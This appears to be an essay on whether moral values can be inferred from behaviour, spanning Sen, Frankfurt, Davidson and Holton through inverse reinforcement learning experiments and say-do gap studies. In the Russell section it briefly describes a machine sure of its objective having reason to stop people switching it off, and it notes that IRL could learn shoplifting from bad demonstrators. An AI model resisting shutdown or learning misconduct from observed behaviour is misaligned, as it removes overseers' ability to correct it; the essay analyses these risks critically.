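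Sen suggests that a meta-ranking can be used to express the wish that one liked smoking less. Such wishes sometimes change behaviour. *Amartya Sen's commitments* describes someone who would enjoy the lamb more but orders the vegetarian dish because she would rather be a person who chooses it. Her order is some evidence of the higher ranking, but someone who loves vegetables would order the same dish. The same commentary notes that nobody yet has a good theory of how principles, loyalties and self-interest combine into a decision, and a program would need one to infer the principles from the decision.

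The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the same idea in 1971 to explain what makes someone a person. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* he describes three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has both desires and doesn't care which wins. If the craving is strong enough, all three take the drug equally often.

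Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a wish about which desire should move one to act. Wanting to have a desire is not enough. In another of his examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, but does not want to act on it. The smoker who wants to quit has a second-order volition not to act on her craving, and it might seem natural to call this her value.

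But Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is still only a desire. The smoker may want to be rid of her craving because her employer dislikes the smell, and it isn't obvious why this wish should override her enjoyment of a cigarette. Watson therefore distinguished what people value from what they want at any level. Sen's meta-rankings have the same limitation, since he says they can also represent a political ideology or a set of class interests. A meta-ranking can express a moral judgement, but someone still has to find out whether a particular one does.

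### Acting against one's judgement

Even if an observer knew which of the smoker's standards were moral, the smoker might act against them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can do this knowingly. R. M. Hare began *The Language of Morals* (1952) by claiming that the surest way to learn a person's moral principles is to study what she does. He thought that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something will do it if she can. If the smoker lights up beside the cot while saying it is wrong, then on Hare's view either she couldn't help it or she didn't fully mean what she said. This is a serious argument for learning values from behaviour, and it explains why we distrust people who profess principles that never affect what they do.

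Donald Davidson set out the difficulty precisely in a 1970 essay, *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* He found three claims plausible that seem to contradict one another:

- If a person wants to do x more than y, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do x if she intentionally does either of them.
- If she judges it better to do x than y, she wants to do x more than y.
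- People sometimes intentionally do y although they believe they could do x and judge that, all things considered, x would be better.

Davidson kept all three by separating two kinds of judgement. "All things considered, abstaining is better" is conditional, because it states what the smoker's reasons support. Similarly, someone who says "judging by the clouds, it will probably rain" isn't committed to saying that it will rain. A person who acts must also reach an outright judgement about what to do. The weak-willed smoker concludes that her reasons as a whole favour abstaining, but judges outright that smoking is better and acts on that. Her two judgements don't contradict each other, but she is irrational because she breaks the principle that one should do what all one's available reasons support.

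If Davidson is right, smoking the cigarette reveals the smoker's outright judgement, so an observer who infers that she thinks smoking is better tonight is correct. But the observer has not learned which option she thinks her reasons support, and that is the judgement she would have to defend if challenged. Many philosophers doubt that Davidson's solution goes far enough, because people often seem to think outright "I shouldn't be doing this" while they do it. If these philosophers are right, the act may not reveal even an outright judgement.

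Weakness of will need not involve morality. In Davidson's example, a man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He considers that skipping one night won't harm them and that getting up will spoil his sleep. He judges it better to stay in bed, but gets up and brushes them anyway. An observer would probably take this as a sign of good sense.

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that in ordinary speech "weakness of will" means giving up a resolution too readily, rather than acting against one's judgement. A resolution is an intention that someone forms to withstand temptations she expects. Suppose the smoker resolves in January to quit. At a party in February she decides that one cigarette with old friends is worth it, and smokes it. She has not acted against her judgement, because the temptation has changed it. In Holton's view she is still weak-willed, since her resolution was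 supposed to withstand such temptations. A smoker who thinks she ought to quit but has never resolved to do so acts against her judgement when she smokes, but she breaks no resolution.

An observer can detect action against judgement only if he knows what the smoker thought as she lit the cigarette. Detecting what Holton describes requires knowing what she resolved in January and whether she had good reason to reconsider. Someone who gives up on quitting the week her mother dies may be revising her plans reasonably. The switch from abstaining to smoking looks the same in every case. Asking her at the party whether she approves of the cigarette would not help, because she does approve of it.

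### When people bind themselves

The best defence of behavioural evidence is that people also act to guard against their own future temptations. They give a friend their cigarettes, delete an app, or ask a casino to refuse them entry. An observer who records only when a smoker smokes misses such steps. If she pays to make smoking harder, her behaviour is evidence, apart from anything she says, that she wants to quit.

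In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested such an arrangement in the Philippines. They offered smokers a savings account to pay into for six months. The smokers then took a urine test for nicotine and its breakdown product, cotinine. Account holders got their money back if they passed and lost it to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent of those offered the account signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests after a year. Because the smokers who received the offer were chosen at random, the contract very probably caused the difference.

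If the offer had no effect on the people who refused it, the whole 3-point increase came from the 11 per cent who signed, and the contract raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11). That is a large effect for a bank account, but the contract made no difference to the result for about three signers in four.

Signing the contract is evidence that a smoker wants to quit and expects to be tempted, which an observer could not learn from counting her cigarettes. A contented smoker who expected to stay contented would have little reason to sign, because the contract could only cost her money. She might sign to please the person offering it or to keep her savings out of reach, but these are usually weaker explanations.

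He learns much less from a refusal, because Hausman's point about belief applies here. Suppose quitting is worth 1,000 pesos to the smoker and she would have to stake 500. She thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of quitting alone and a 20 per cent chance with the contract. Signing would raise her expected benefit by 150 pesos (15 per cent of 1,000), but her expected loss would be 400 (80 per cent of 500), so she refuses. If she thought the contract would give her a 60 per cent chance, the expected gain would be 550 and the expected loss 200, and she would sign. Her wish to quit is equally strong in both cases. Others may refuse because they are sure they can quit without help, or because they distrust the bank. So the 89 per cent who refused did not necessarily all want to go on smoking.

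It is harder to show that the want behind the signature is the truer one. If the smoker signs on Monday and smokes on Friday, an observer still has to assume that her view on Monday was the right one. She was willing to pay for it, but on Friday she knows what going without a cigarette feels like, which she may have underestimated on Monday. People also protect the opposite want in the same way, as when a smoker buys a large carton on Sunday so that she will still have cigarettes the next time she resolves to quit.

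*Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* gives a reason to side with the contract the smoker signed. It disputes Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction, in which an addict weighs present pleasure against future harm and may conclude that the habit is worth it. The chapter argues that people have prudential commitments to themselves, which limit how far they ought to discount their later welfare. If so, the smoker is wrong on Friday by a standard she accepts. This is a plausible view of prudence, but it depends on a claim about how people ought to choose, which neither signing a contract nor smoking a cigarette can establish.

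Some acts of self-binding seem to express an ethical value. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her. He gains nothing from this, so self-interest is an unlikely explanation. But a man who makes it impossible for himself to back out of a revenge killing also gives something up. The smoker's deposit is even more ambiguous, because she may have signed to protect the baby, to protect her own lungs, or to save money.

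### Discarding the suspect choices

Welfare economists face the same conflict between Monday and Friday, because they have traditionally judged policies by whether people get what they choose. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a 2009 article, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep choice as the standard while admitting that people choose inconsistently. They describe each choice by the set of options X and an ancillary condition d, a feature of the situation that may affect what the person chooses but that should not affect how an outsider evaluates the options. The time at which she decides could be such a condition, and so could the order of dishes in a cafeteria. They then define a relation P*:

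x P* y if, for every accepted pair (X, d) in which both x and y are available, she does not choose y.

If the smoker would choose abstaining over smoking whenever she was asked, then abstaining is unambiguously better for her in this sense. But she chooses abstaining on Monday and smoking on Friday, so neither option stands in the relation P* to the other, and the method gives no verdict. It avoids guessing at what she thinks or feels, but it gives her no guidance on the decision where she most needs it.

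To reach a verdict, Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard suspect choices. Their example is American visitors to London who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. These pedestrians have plainly misperceived their options, so nobody would infer that they want to be hit. The rule works very well in such cases, and facts about attention and perception can show which choices to discard. The smoker on Friday is a harder case. She sees the packet, knows what it contains and can recite the health warning. Evidence that the sight of the packet set off a craving would explain her choice, but it would not show that the choice was a mistake. The smell of bread sets off hunger in much the same way, and that does not make eating the bread a mistake.

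In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise much behavioural economics for picturing a person as a perfectly rational chooser inside a faulty psychological shell. Their example is a diner who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with unlimited attention, memory, reasoning power and self-control, he might still feel more like having cake when it was in front of him. This would not be a mistake in reasoning, so correcting his reasoning would not reveal which he "really" prefers.

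The objection is strong against anyone who assumes that a consistent inner chooser must exist. It is weaker against the relation P*, which can leave cake and fruit unranked. It also does not show that people have no stable preferences at all, since few diners would choose a rotten apple, wherever it was placed.

Even where purified preferences exist, they would fall short of ethical values. A parent with perfect self-control and complete information may want to smoke by the cot and not care about the harm. Removing his errors makes his preference consistent without giving him a standard by which he would criticise it.

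### Should an AI system aim at preferences?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies several of these arguments to artificial intelligence, criticising what it calls the preferentist approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarises that approach as assuming that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that training AI systems on preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

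Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the first assumption, arguing that a ranking of options leaves out what a value means. "Cruel" and "honest" both describe and evaluate conduct, and a person who understands them can apply them to cases she has never met. They add that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good. Suppose the smoker is torn between an evening with her brother and an evening at choir practice, and picks each half the time. In a Boltzmann model, this means the two evenings have equal reward. A charge of one euro per cigarette cut her odds of smoking to a third, so under the model a one-euro bonus for choir practice should triple her odds of choosing it, from even to three to one. If she still chose it only half the time, she might have no common scale for the two evenings, but the model would have to explain this by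 treating her choices as noisier.

They also reject the second assumption. They draw on arguments that a rational person need not maximise expected utility, and point out that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They conclude that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. We already hold doctors and lawyers to standards suited to their roles. A good doctor, for example, doesn't prescribe whatever a patient prefers or impose her own idea of a good life.

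Smart and colleagues scored 94 papers on value alignment against a list of questions to measure how common the preferentist approach is. They initially assumed that papers would define values, and added a question about this after a first reading, when they found that few did. Most of the 94 did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The sampling probably exaggerates this somewhat. Smart and colleagues collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited any of four influential papers about training AI systems with human feedback, favouring the most cited. Such work is more likely than other work to be about preferences, but this doesn't explain why so few papers define values.

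Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the objection further in *Full-Stack Alignment*, arguing that a revealed preference combines values with addictions, social pressure and passing fads, with no way to separate them. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether ambition or other people's expectations drive her. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tried to fix this, for instance by excluding choices made under ancillary conditions, but reply that somebody has to decide which conditions are ancillary. These fixes also only filter out influences on choice, so discarding the smoker's cravings would not reveal that she cares about her baby's health because she wants to be a responsible parent.

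Edelman and colleagues argue that such reasons matter because people use them to settle new cases and to argue with one another. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, each may have arguments about truth-seeking and human dignity that could change the other's mind, but the rankings alone make the disagreement look like a difference in taste. Similarly, a model that contains only preferences can represent that a society stopped accepting slavery, but not that this was an improvement.

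Thick models of value restrict what can count as a value and represent the reasons behind it. Their proponents say the idea is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The models also need normative assumptions of their own. Their proponents want to separate values that most people would recognise as legitimate, such as love and responsibility, from tastes and addictions. But parents in 1950 could easily have got most of their neighbours to approve of smoking indoors. Thick models still require a judgement about what counts as a value, but they make that judgement explicit, which at least lets other people dispute it.

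Stuart Russell, one of the two inventors of inverse reinforcement learning, has given the best-known defence of preferences. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, that it should begin uncertain about what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. By preferences he means everything a person might care about, including other people's welfare and the distant future. He also accepts that people act irrationally, and that a machine would have to understand how they think to learn what they want.

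This answers much of the criticism. If preferences include everything the smoker cares about, they include her concern for the baby and her wish to be a better parent. The machine's uncertainty also helps. A machine that is sure of its objective has reason to stop people from switching it off. One that is unsure can take someone's reaching for the switch as evidence that it has misunderstood her, and so has reason to allow it. Russell also does not want machines to have values of their own. Someone has to decide which values a machine should promote, and he would rather leave that to the people it serves than to its designers. Role-based standards raise the same worry, because somebody has to write them and the negotiations may favour whoever is best organised.

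The more broadly the reply defines "preference", the less behaviour can reveal about what falls under it. Hausman's total ranking had the same problem. Russell's position also leaves the designers with moral decisions to make. He considers giving no weight to people's wishes for others to suffer, a restriction that Harsanyi had also defended. Most people would agree with this restriction, but they would not have learned it by observing people who want others to suffer.

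Suppose that on a cold evening the smoker asks a machine of the kind Russell proposes to bring her lighter to the baby's room. Because the machine is uncertain about what she wants, it can ask her, which is an advantage over a machine that predicts she will smoke and fetches the lighter. She answers that she wants to smoke there and that it would be wrong. She has now told the machine both her preference for tonight and her ethical value, but it still has to decide which to serve.

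## Programs that learn moral values from demonstrations

The smoker can tell a machine that it would be wrong to smoke beside the cot. Some researchers have tried to build programs that learn such standards from the behaviour of real or simulated people, without being told them. In each experiment, somebody supplied part of the moral content before the program began learning from behaviour.

### A rule that depends on the past

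Some moral rules depend on what happened earlier. If the smoker promised her sister last week not to smoke indoors, smoking indoors tonight is wrong in a way it wasn't before the promise, even though the room looks the same. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could learn such a rule.

They simulated a robot looking after a sick person who wants care at some times and not at others. At each time step there is a 10 per cent chance that she consents to care and a 10 per cent chance that she withdraws consent. Otherwise she gives no signal and her wishes stay as they were. The robot should give care if and only if her last signal was consent. Kasenberg and colleagues write this norm in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

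G((consent → (X care U withdrawal)) ∧ (withdrawal → (¬X care U consent))).

G means "now and at every later step", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". Whenever the person consents, the robot must give care until she withdraws consent, and whenever she withdraws it, the robot must give none until she consents again.

In each of 500 trials, a program built to follow the norm demonstrated it in 30 runs of 30 steps. A standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program then inferred a reward function from these runs and acted on it. In every trial, the IRL program acted wrongly on 30 to 70 per cent of the steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted. A robot that always gave care, or never did, would also be wrong about half the time.

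Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to the program's lack of memory. Under an ordinary reward function, the best action depends only on the current state, and when the person gives no signal, the state doesn't include her last one. This is a real limitation, but their example doesn't quite demonstrate it, because the state does include whether the robot gave care at the previous step. A robot could therefore follow the norm perfectly by obeying each signal and repeating its last action when there is none. A reward function with a number for every combination of state and action could reward that behaviour. But the program in the experiment had only one number for each of the six possible states, whatever the action. The robot's action affects the next state in the same way in every state, so with such a reward function the same action is always best.

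The failure therefore comes partly from the form of the reward function. Memory would matter more if the person needed care only every few hours, because the robot couldn't tell whether she had withdrawn consent just from the fact that it had given no care a minute ago.

One objection is that the designer could add the person's current consent to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues agree that this would work here, but reply that a designer who knows which facts about the past will matter already more or less knows the norm. A designer who doesn't know would have to include everything that has ever happened, and then the robot would never be in the same state twice. This reply is convincing for a robot that has to discover unfamiliar rules, but less so for one in a care home, where everyone knows that consent matters and the robot mainly has to learn how patients express it.

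Kasenberg and colleagues' own method, norm inference, searches for a temporal logic formula that fits the behaviour, and keeps track of whatever part of the past that formula requires. It favours formulas that are short and that the demonstrator breaks much less than someone acting at random would. In principle it could find the consent norm, but they do not report testing this, and they expect the search to take a long time.

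Kasenberg and colleagues also tested norm inference on demonstrators that had no norms. In 50 trials, a simulated agent moved around a 4-by-4 grid to collect rewards that the experimenters had set at random. Norm inference still produced formulas, and a program that followed them often earned almost as much reward as the demonstrator had. Kasenberg and colleagues consider this a strength, because the method can predict behaviour that no norm guides. But it also means that finding a formula is not evidence that a person holds the norm it expresses.

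The researchers supplied the moral content of the consent experiment by including consent and its withdrawal in the description of each situation and by choosing a demonstrator that always followed the norm. A program learns worse conduct from worse demonstrators. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a shop where a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the customer, and where the penalty for shoplifting is 100. Buying the trinket leaves the customer 30 better off. Stealing it is worth 60 − 100q on average, where q is the probability of being caught, so stealing is the better choice for the customer whenever q is below 0.3. A program that used IRL on such customers would learn to shoplift.

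### Generosity in a kitchen game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culturally-attuned AI* that an AI system should learn the values of the community where it operates, much as a child does, because no single moral code suits every culture. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*.

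In a game, two chefs in adjoining kitchens have 60 seconds to make onion soup and earn 10 points for each bowl they deliver. The chef on the left has onions close by, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can help the neighbour by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup. Each participant played the left-hand chef in the first round. The neighbour was a computer program, though participants didn't know this, and it called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

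Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but people within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. In an earlier version of the work, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. It is also unclear how much of the difference is cultural, because women made up 78 per cent of the White players and 52 per cent of the Latino players, and gender affected how much people shared.

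Oliveira and colleagues then extracted 2,958 episodes from the first round in which a player picked up an onion and took it somewhere. The player left the onion on the bridge in 476 of them. They used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to train one program on the Latino players' episodes and another on the White players'. The reward function depended on 18 numbers describing the game, such as the chef's position relative to the stove and whether there was an onion on the bridge. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the program trained on Latino players assigned a value of 0.27 to the neighbour's having an onion, and the one trained on White players assigned 0.08. The first program also assigned a higher value to sharing in six new kitchen layouts.

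The most ambitious test used a different task, in which a program occasionally receives an income, has expenses at every step, and can give one unit of money to a poorer neighbour. Oliveira and colleagues matched the old features to the new ones by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", with the same learned value, and an onion in the agent's own pot became the agent's own money. They also added a penalty for running out of money. The program with the value 0.27 donated more often than the one with 0.08.

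This is a weak test of whether the program learned a general value, because the researchers carried over the number that determines how much a neighbour's money matters. A better test would be to have the two groups of people play the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest this, and warn that a single game may not capture a culture's values. They mention a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played an economic game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

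### Kindness or reputation

Someone who put an onion on the bridge may have felt sorry for the neighbour or thought it fair to make up for the unequal kitchens. She may have wanted the calls for help to stop, or the neighbour and the experimenters to think well of her. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded only behaviour, not what players believed or intended. Helping also cost players no money, because their pay didn't depend on their points.

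The program could not tell kindness from reputation-seeking. Suppose that helping is worth k to a player out of kindness, and a further r if she thinks someone will notice. Every player thought there was someone in the next kitchen, so the data could reveal only the sum:

k + r = 0.27.

A kind player with k = 0.27 and r = 0 behaves exactly like a vain one with k = 0 and r = 0.27. An experimenter could tell them apart by letting some players leave onions anonymously. If the value of helping then fell to 0.08, kindness would account for 0.08 and reputation for 0.19. But the experimenter would have to think of reputation beforehand, include it among the features, and convince the players that nobody was watching. Even then, k would combine concern for the neighbour (Sen's "sympathy") with a belief that one ought to help (his "commitment"), and only the belief is an ethical value.

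The later rounds offer some evidence but don't settle the matter. In round two the players moved to the harder kitchen, where a randomly chosen half received onions from the neighbour. When they returned to the easier kitchen, those who had received help shared considerably more than they had at first, while the others hardly changed. Gratitude or a norm of returning favours would explain this, but the players may just have learned how much a free onion helps.

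The experiment's moral content came partly from behaviour, because the players did give onions away. But Oliveira and colleagues chose a game in which one act was clearly generous, included the neighbour's onion among the features, and decided whose conduct represented a culture. If a group had sabotaged its neighbours, a program trained the same way could have learned spite. The researchers accept that such programs might learn prejudice from a community, and propose filters on what a program learns and does. Those filters would need a moral standard that the program had not learned from the same behaviour.

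### Values with names

A program that learns a single reward function can't identify which part of it is moral. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore names values explicitly and separates what a value means from how much it matters to a particular person. In the paper's example, a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability chooses between two routes. Each route has a score for each value, where higher is better. Efficiency matters twice as much to this driver as sustainability, so a route's total is twice its efficiency score plus its sustainability score.

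| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

She takes the motorway because its advantage in sustainability is large enough to outweigh the city route's advantage on the value she cares about more.

Learning has two stages. In the first, experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and rate from 0 to 1 how strongly they favour one over the other. The strength of each preference comes from the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to the two routes' scores on that value, so for sustainability the motorway would get about 0.69 against the city route. A neural network learns from many such comparisons to score routes that no expert has rated. In the second stage, IRL uses a driver's own choices to estimate how much weight she gives each value.

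Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' program learns to apply values to new cases and estimates how much weight each person gives each value. But people must supply the list of values and the expert comparisons. The researchers also assume that everyone involved understands the values in roughly the same way, that nobody prefers less of a value to more, and that people choose rationally according to their weights.

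Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many people as possible, even at great risk to themselves). In the other, drivers on a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai balance sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The simulated people do act on fixed weights, and the researchers leave testing how well the model describes real people to later work.

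Naming the values makes a program's conclusions much easier to check, but the names can also imply motives that people don't have. In the road simulation, sustainability means low fuel consumption. A driver who wants to save money on petrol would choose many of the same routes as one who worries about the climate, and the program would label both as valuing sustainability.

The assumption that people act on their values causes more trouble. Suppose the program is given the values "comfort" and "the baby's health", and observes that the smoker lights up beside the cot on most cold evenings. It will infer that she gives the baby's health little weight compared with comfort. She may give it great weight whenever she judges her own conduct, but the model cannot represent a judgement that she fails to act on. The model also allows enough comfort to outweigh any harm to the baby. Holgado-Sánchez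 and colleagues state that their model evaluates options by their consequences and contains no absolute duties.

### The naturalistic fallacy

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that learning ethics from conduct involves a logical mistake. "Values" can mean what people find desirable or what is ethically right. Observation can establish what people find desirable, but inferring what is right from observation alone commits the naturalistic fallacy, which ignores the gap between "is" and "ought" that Armstrong and Mindermann also invoked. Kim and colleagues use a modest version of this idea, taken from the philosopher Daniel Singer, that no valid argument reaches a normative conclusion from premises with no normative content. For example, the fact that few people are honest doesn't imply that dishonesty is ethical.

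The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that machines ought to have our values. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) discusses this premise, but Kim and colleagues reject it because people regularly behave in ways that machines should not copy. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim, Hooker and Donaldson grant that the premise makes the argument valid, but ask what facts could justify it.

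Designers can avoid bad examples by choosing demonstrators carefully, but to do so they must already have a standard of good behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians. Designers would still need such a standard if they chose moral philosophers as demonstrators, because research has found philosophers' judgements about as vulnerable to bias as other people's.

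Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid in which ethical principles determine what to ask and observation supplies the answer. One of their principles is generalisation. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with taking it. He can't rationally believe that he would still get away with it if everyone with those reasons stole, because shops would tighten their security. They write the test as

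◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

C(x) means that the reasons apply to person x, A(x) means that x performs the act, and ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reasons to justify the act. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "person a can rationally believe that". The thief fails the test if he cannot rationally believe that everyone could act on his reasons while those reasons still applied to him. An observer could help settle this by asking shopkeepers how they would respond to widespread theft.

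A further principle requires people to respect one another's autonomy. Another requires them to choose, from the acts that the other principles allow, one that they can rationally believe does the most good overall. What people in a particular place consider acceptable helps determine what is right there, although it isn't the source of the principles. Where drivers expect others to pull out without waiting for a gap in the traffic, doing so may be safe, but elsewhere it could cause an accident.

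### A town that cheats on a tax

In a hypothetical town, each of 1,000 households owes 100 euros a year for a clinic. Nobody checks claims for exemption, and 800 households claim one they aren't entitled to. An IRL program would infer that most households would rather keep the money than pay, which is probably true. But the evidence doesn't show that they think cheating is right, since many may be ashamed of it. Concluding that cheating *is* right would be the fallacy that Kim and colleagues describe.

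Their own method does better, though its result depends on the household's reasons. If a household cheats because it wants the money, can get away with it, and will still have a clinic, its plan fails the generalisation test, because the clinic would close if everyone did the same. A household that doesn't care about the clinic has only the first two reasons. Its plan passes the test if it can rationally believe that everyone could act on those reasons without consequences. It might believe this because most of the town already does, unless the town would start checking once nobody paid. The plan would still violate the principle of doing the most good if 100 euros helped people more at the clinic than in the household's pocket, and violating one principle is enough to make it wrong. So what most of the town does can count as wrong under this method, but applying it requires moral principles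 that don't come from observation and an honest account of the household's reasons, which conduct alone doesn't reveal.

Defenders of learning from behaviour can reply that they only want to find out what people value, not to derive what is right. Kim and colleagues accept that this involves no fallacy. They discuss a program that estimated how much people in different regions value different potential victims, using answers to the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should save. They do not object to the estimates as a summary of attitudes. But they point out that leaving race out of the dilemmas is itself an ethical choice, and would make the summary inaccurate for a culture that values a minority less.

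The reply works as long as the program only reports its findings. An assistant that filled in tax forms by following local practice would claim the false exemption, so someone would have to decide whether it should follow local practice. What people do may also be a poor guide to what they value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people would endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles. This avoids the dispute about moral truth, but the tax forms would do little to reveal such principles. Many of the 800 households might, on reflection, endorse a rule that everyone pays.

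A more promising reply is that conduct can be evidence for a moral view without entailing it. Singer's principle concerns valid arguments, whose premises guarantee their conclusions, and most evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Suppose an observer thinks the tax is equally likely to be fair or unfair. He also thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that most people would cheat on an unfair tax, and a 60 per cent chance that most would cheat on a fair but unchecked one. Learning that most households cheat then raises his probability that the tax is unfair from 50 to 60 per cent. If he thought that most people would cheat on any unchecked tax, he would learn nothing about its fairness from their cheating.

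This reply avoids the fallacy, but the observer needs a basis for his figures of 90 and 60 per cent. To estimate them from other taxes, he would have to know which of those taxes were fair. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can check how reliable experts are without an independent way to identify sound principles. The observer could start from clear cases, such as a tax that only a persecuted minority had to pay, but he would then be relying on his own moral judgement.

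He could also learn more from the pattern of cheating than from how common it is. If the same households pay in full all the other taxes that nobody checks, greed is a poor explanation, and they more likely object to this tax. Their objection might be mistaken, but it would give him a reason to find out how the tax works and who benefits from it.

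## Experiments comparing moral conduct with moral statements

Nobody asked the households in the tax example what they thought of cheating. In a laboratory, researchers can describe a moral choice to some people, have others face it, and compare the answers with the conduct. They often differ a lot. But because the answers and the conduct usually come from different people, a gap doesn't prove that anyone broke their own standard. The wording of the question can also cause a gap.

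### Money against a stranger's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend it on protecting a stranger from electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, paying £1 cancelled the shock, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing left it at full strength. The participants had met the stranger and felt a mild shock themselves. After each choice, they watched a hand react on video. At the end, the experimenters multiplied whatever money each participant had left by a random number from 1 to 10, so keeping everything could earn them up to £200. The stranger was the experimenters' accomplice, and the video was prerecorded.

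Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep £1.53 on average, while those who faced the choice kept £12.52. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 others to predict the result, and 74 per cent wrongly thought that people would inflict less harm if the shocks were real.

Disbelief in the shocks doesn't seem to explain why participants kept the money. The researchers excluded four people with serious doubts, and the 15 who expressed the least doubt still kept £11.75 on average.

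The form of the question probably explains part of the gap. In the written version, people had to choose between spending their £20 to stop all the shocks and keeping it at the other person's expense, so anyone who would rather split the money had to pick an extreme. The reported average and spread are consistent with 24 people choosing to spend everything and two choosing to keep everything. In the real version, people could compromise over 20 rounds, and they gave up £7.48 on average.

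Another result suggests that real money mattered less than it seems. Fifteen people went through the whole procedure, including the meeting and the sample shock, but only imagined the money and the stranger's shocks. They kept about as much as the people who played for real. With groups this small, the comparison could have missed a difference of about £3, but not one of £11. Two less detailed versions, one with a longer description and one with 20 imagined rounds but no meeting or sample shock, gave results between those of the brief question and the full procedure. Most of the gap between what people said they would do and what they did therefore seems to come from how little detail the brief question gave. An observer may be able to find out fairly well what people would do by asking them, if he describes the situation fully.

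Economists call such gaps hypothetical bias and usually measure them by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they do pay. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their values about threefold on average when the payment was imaginary. The exaggeration varied with the type of good and how the researchers asked. People who read FeldmanHall and colleagues' short description said they would spend £18.47 on the stranger, about 2.5 times as much as participants spent when the money was real. So moral questions may produce no more exaggeration than questions about ordinary goods. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, an observer could still learn from their answers what matters most to them.

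People sometimes behave more morally than they predict. In a 2011 study by Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould, one group of students took a maths test on which they could cheat, while another group only imagined taking it and predicted how much they would cheat. The students who took the test cheated less than the other group predicted for themselves.

### Five mice or one

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Some philosophers think she should divert it because fewer people would die. Others think it would be wrong to harm one person to save the rest. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, turned the problem into a choice people actually faced. Each of 192 students at Ghent University entered a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding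 one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

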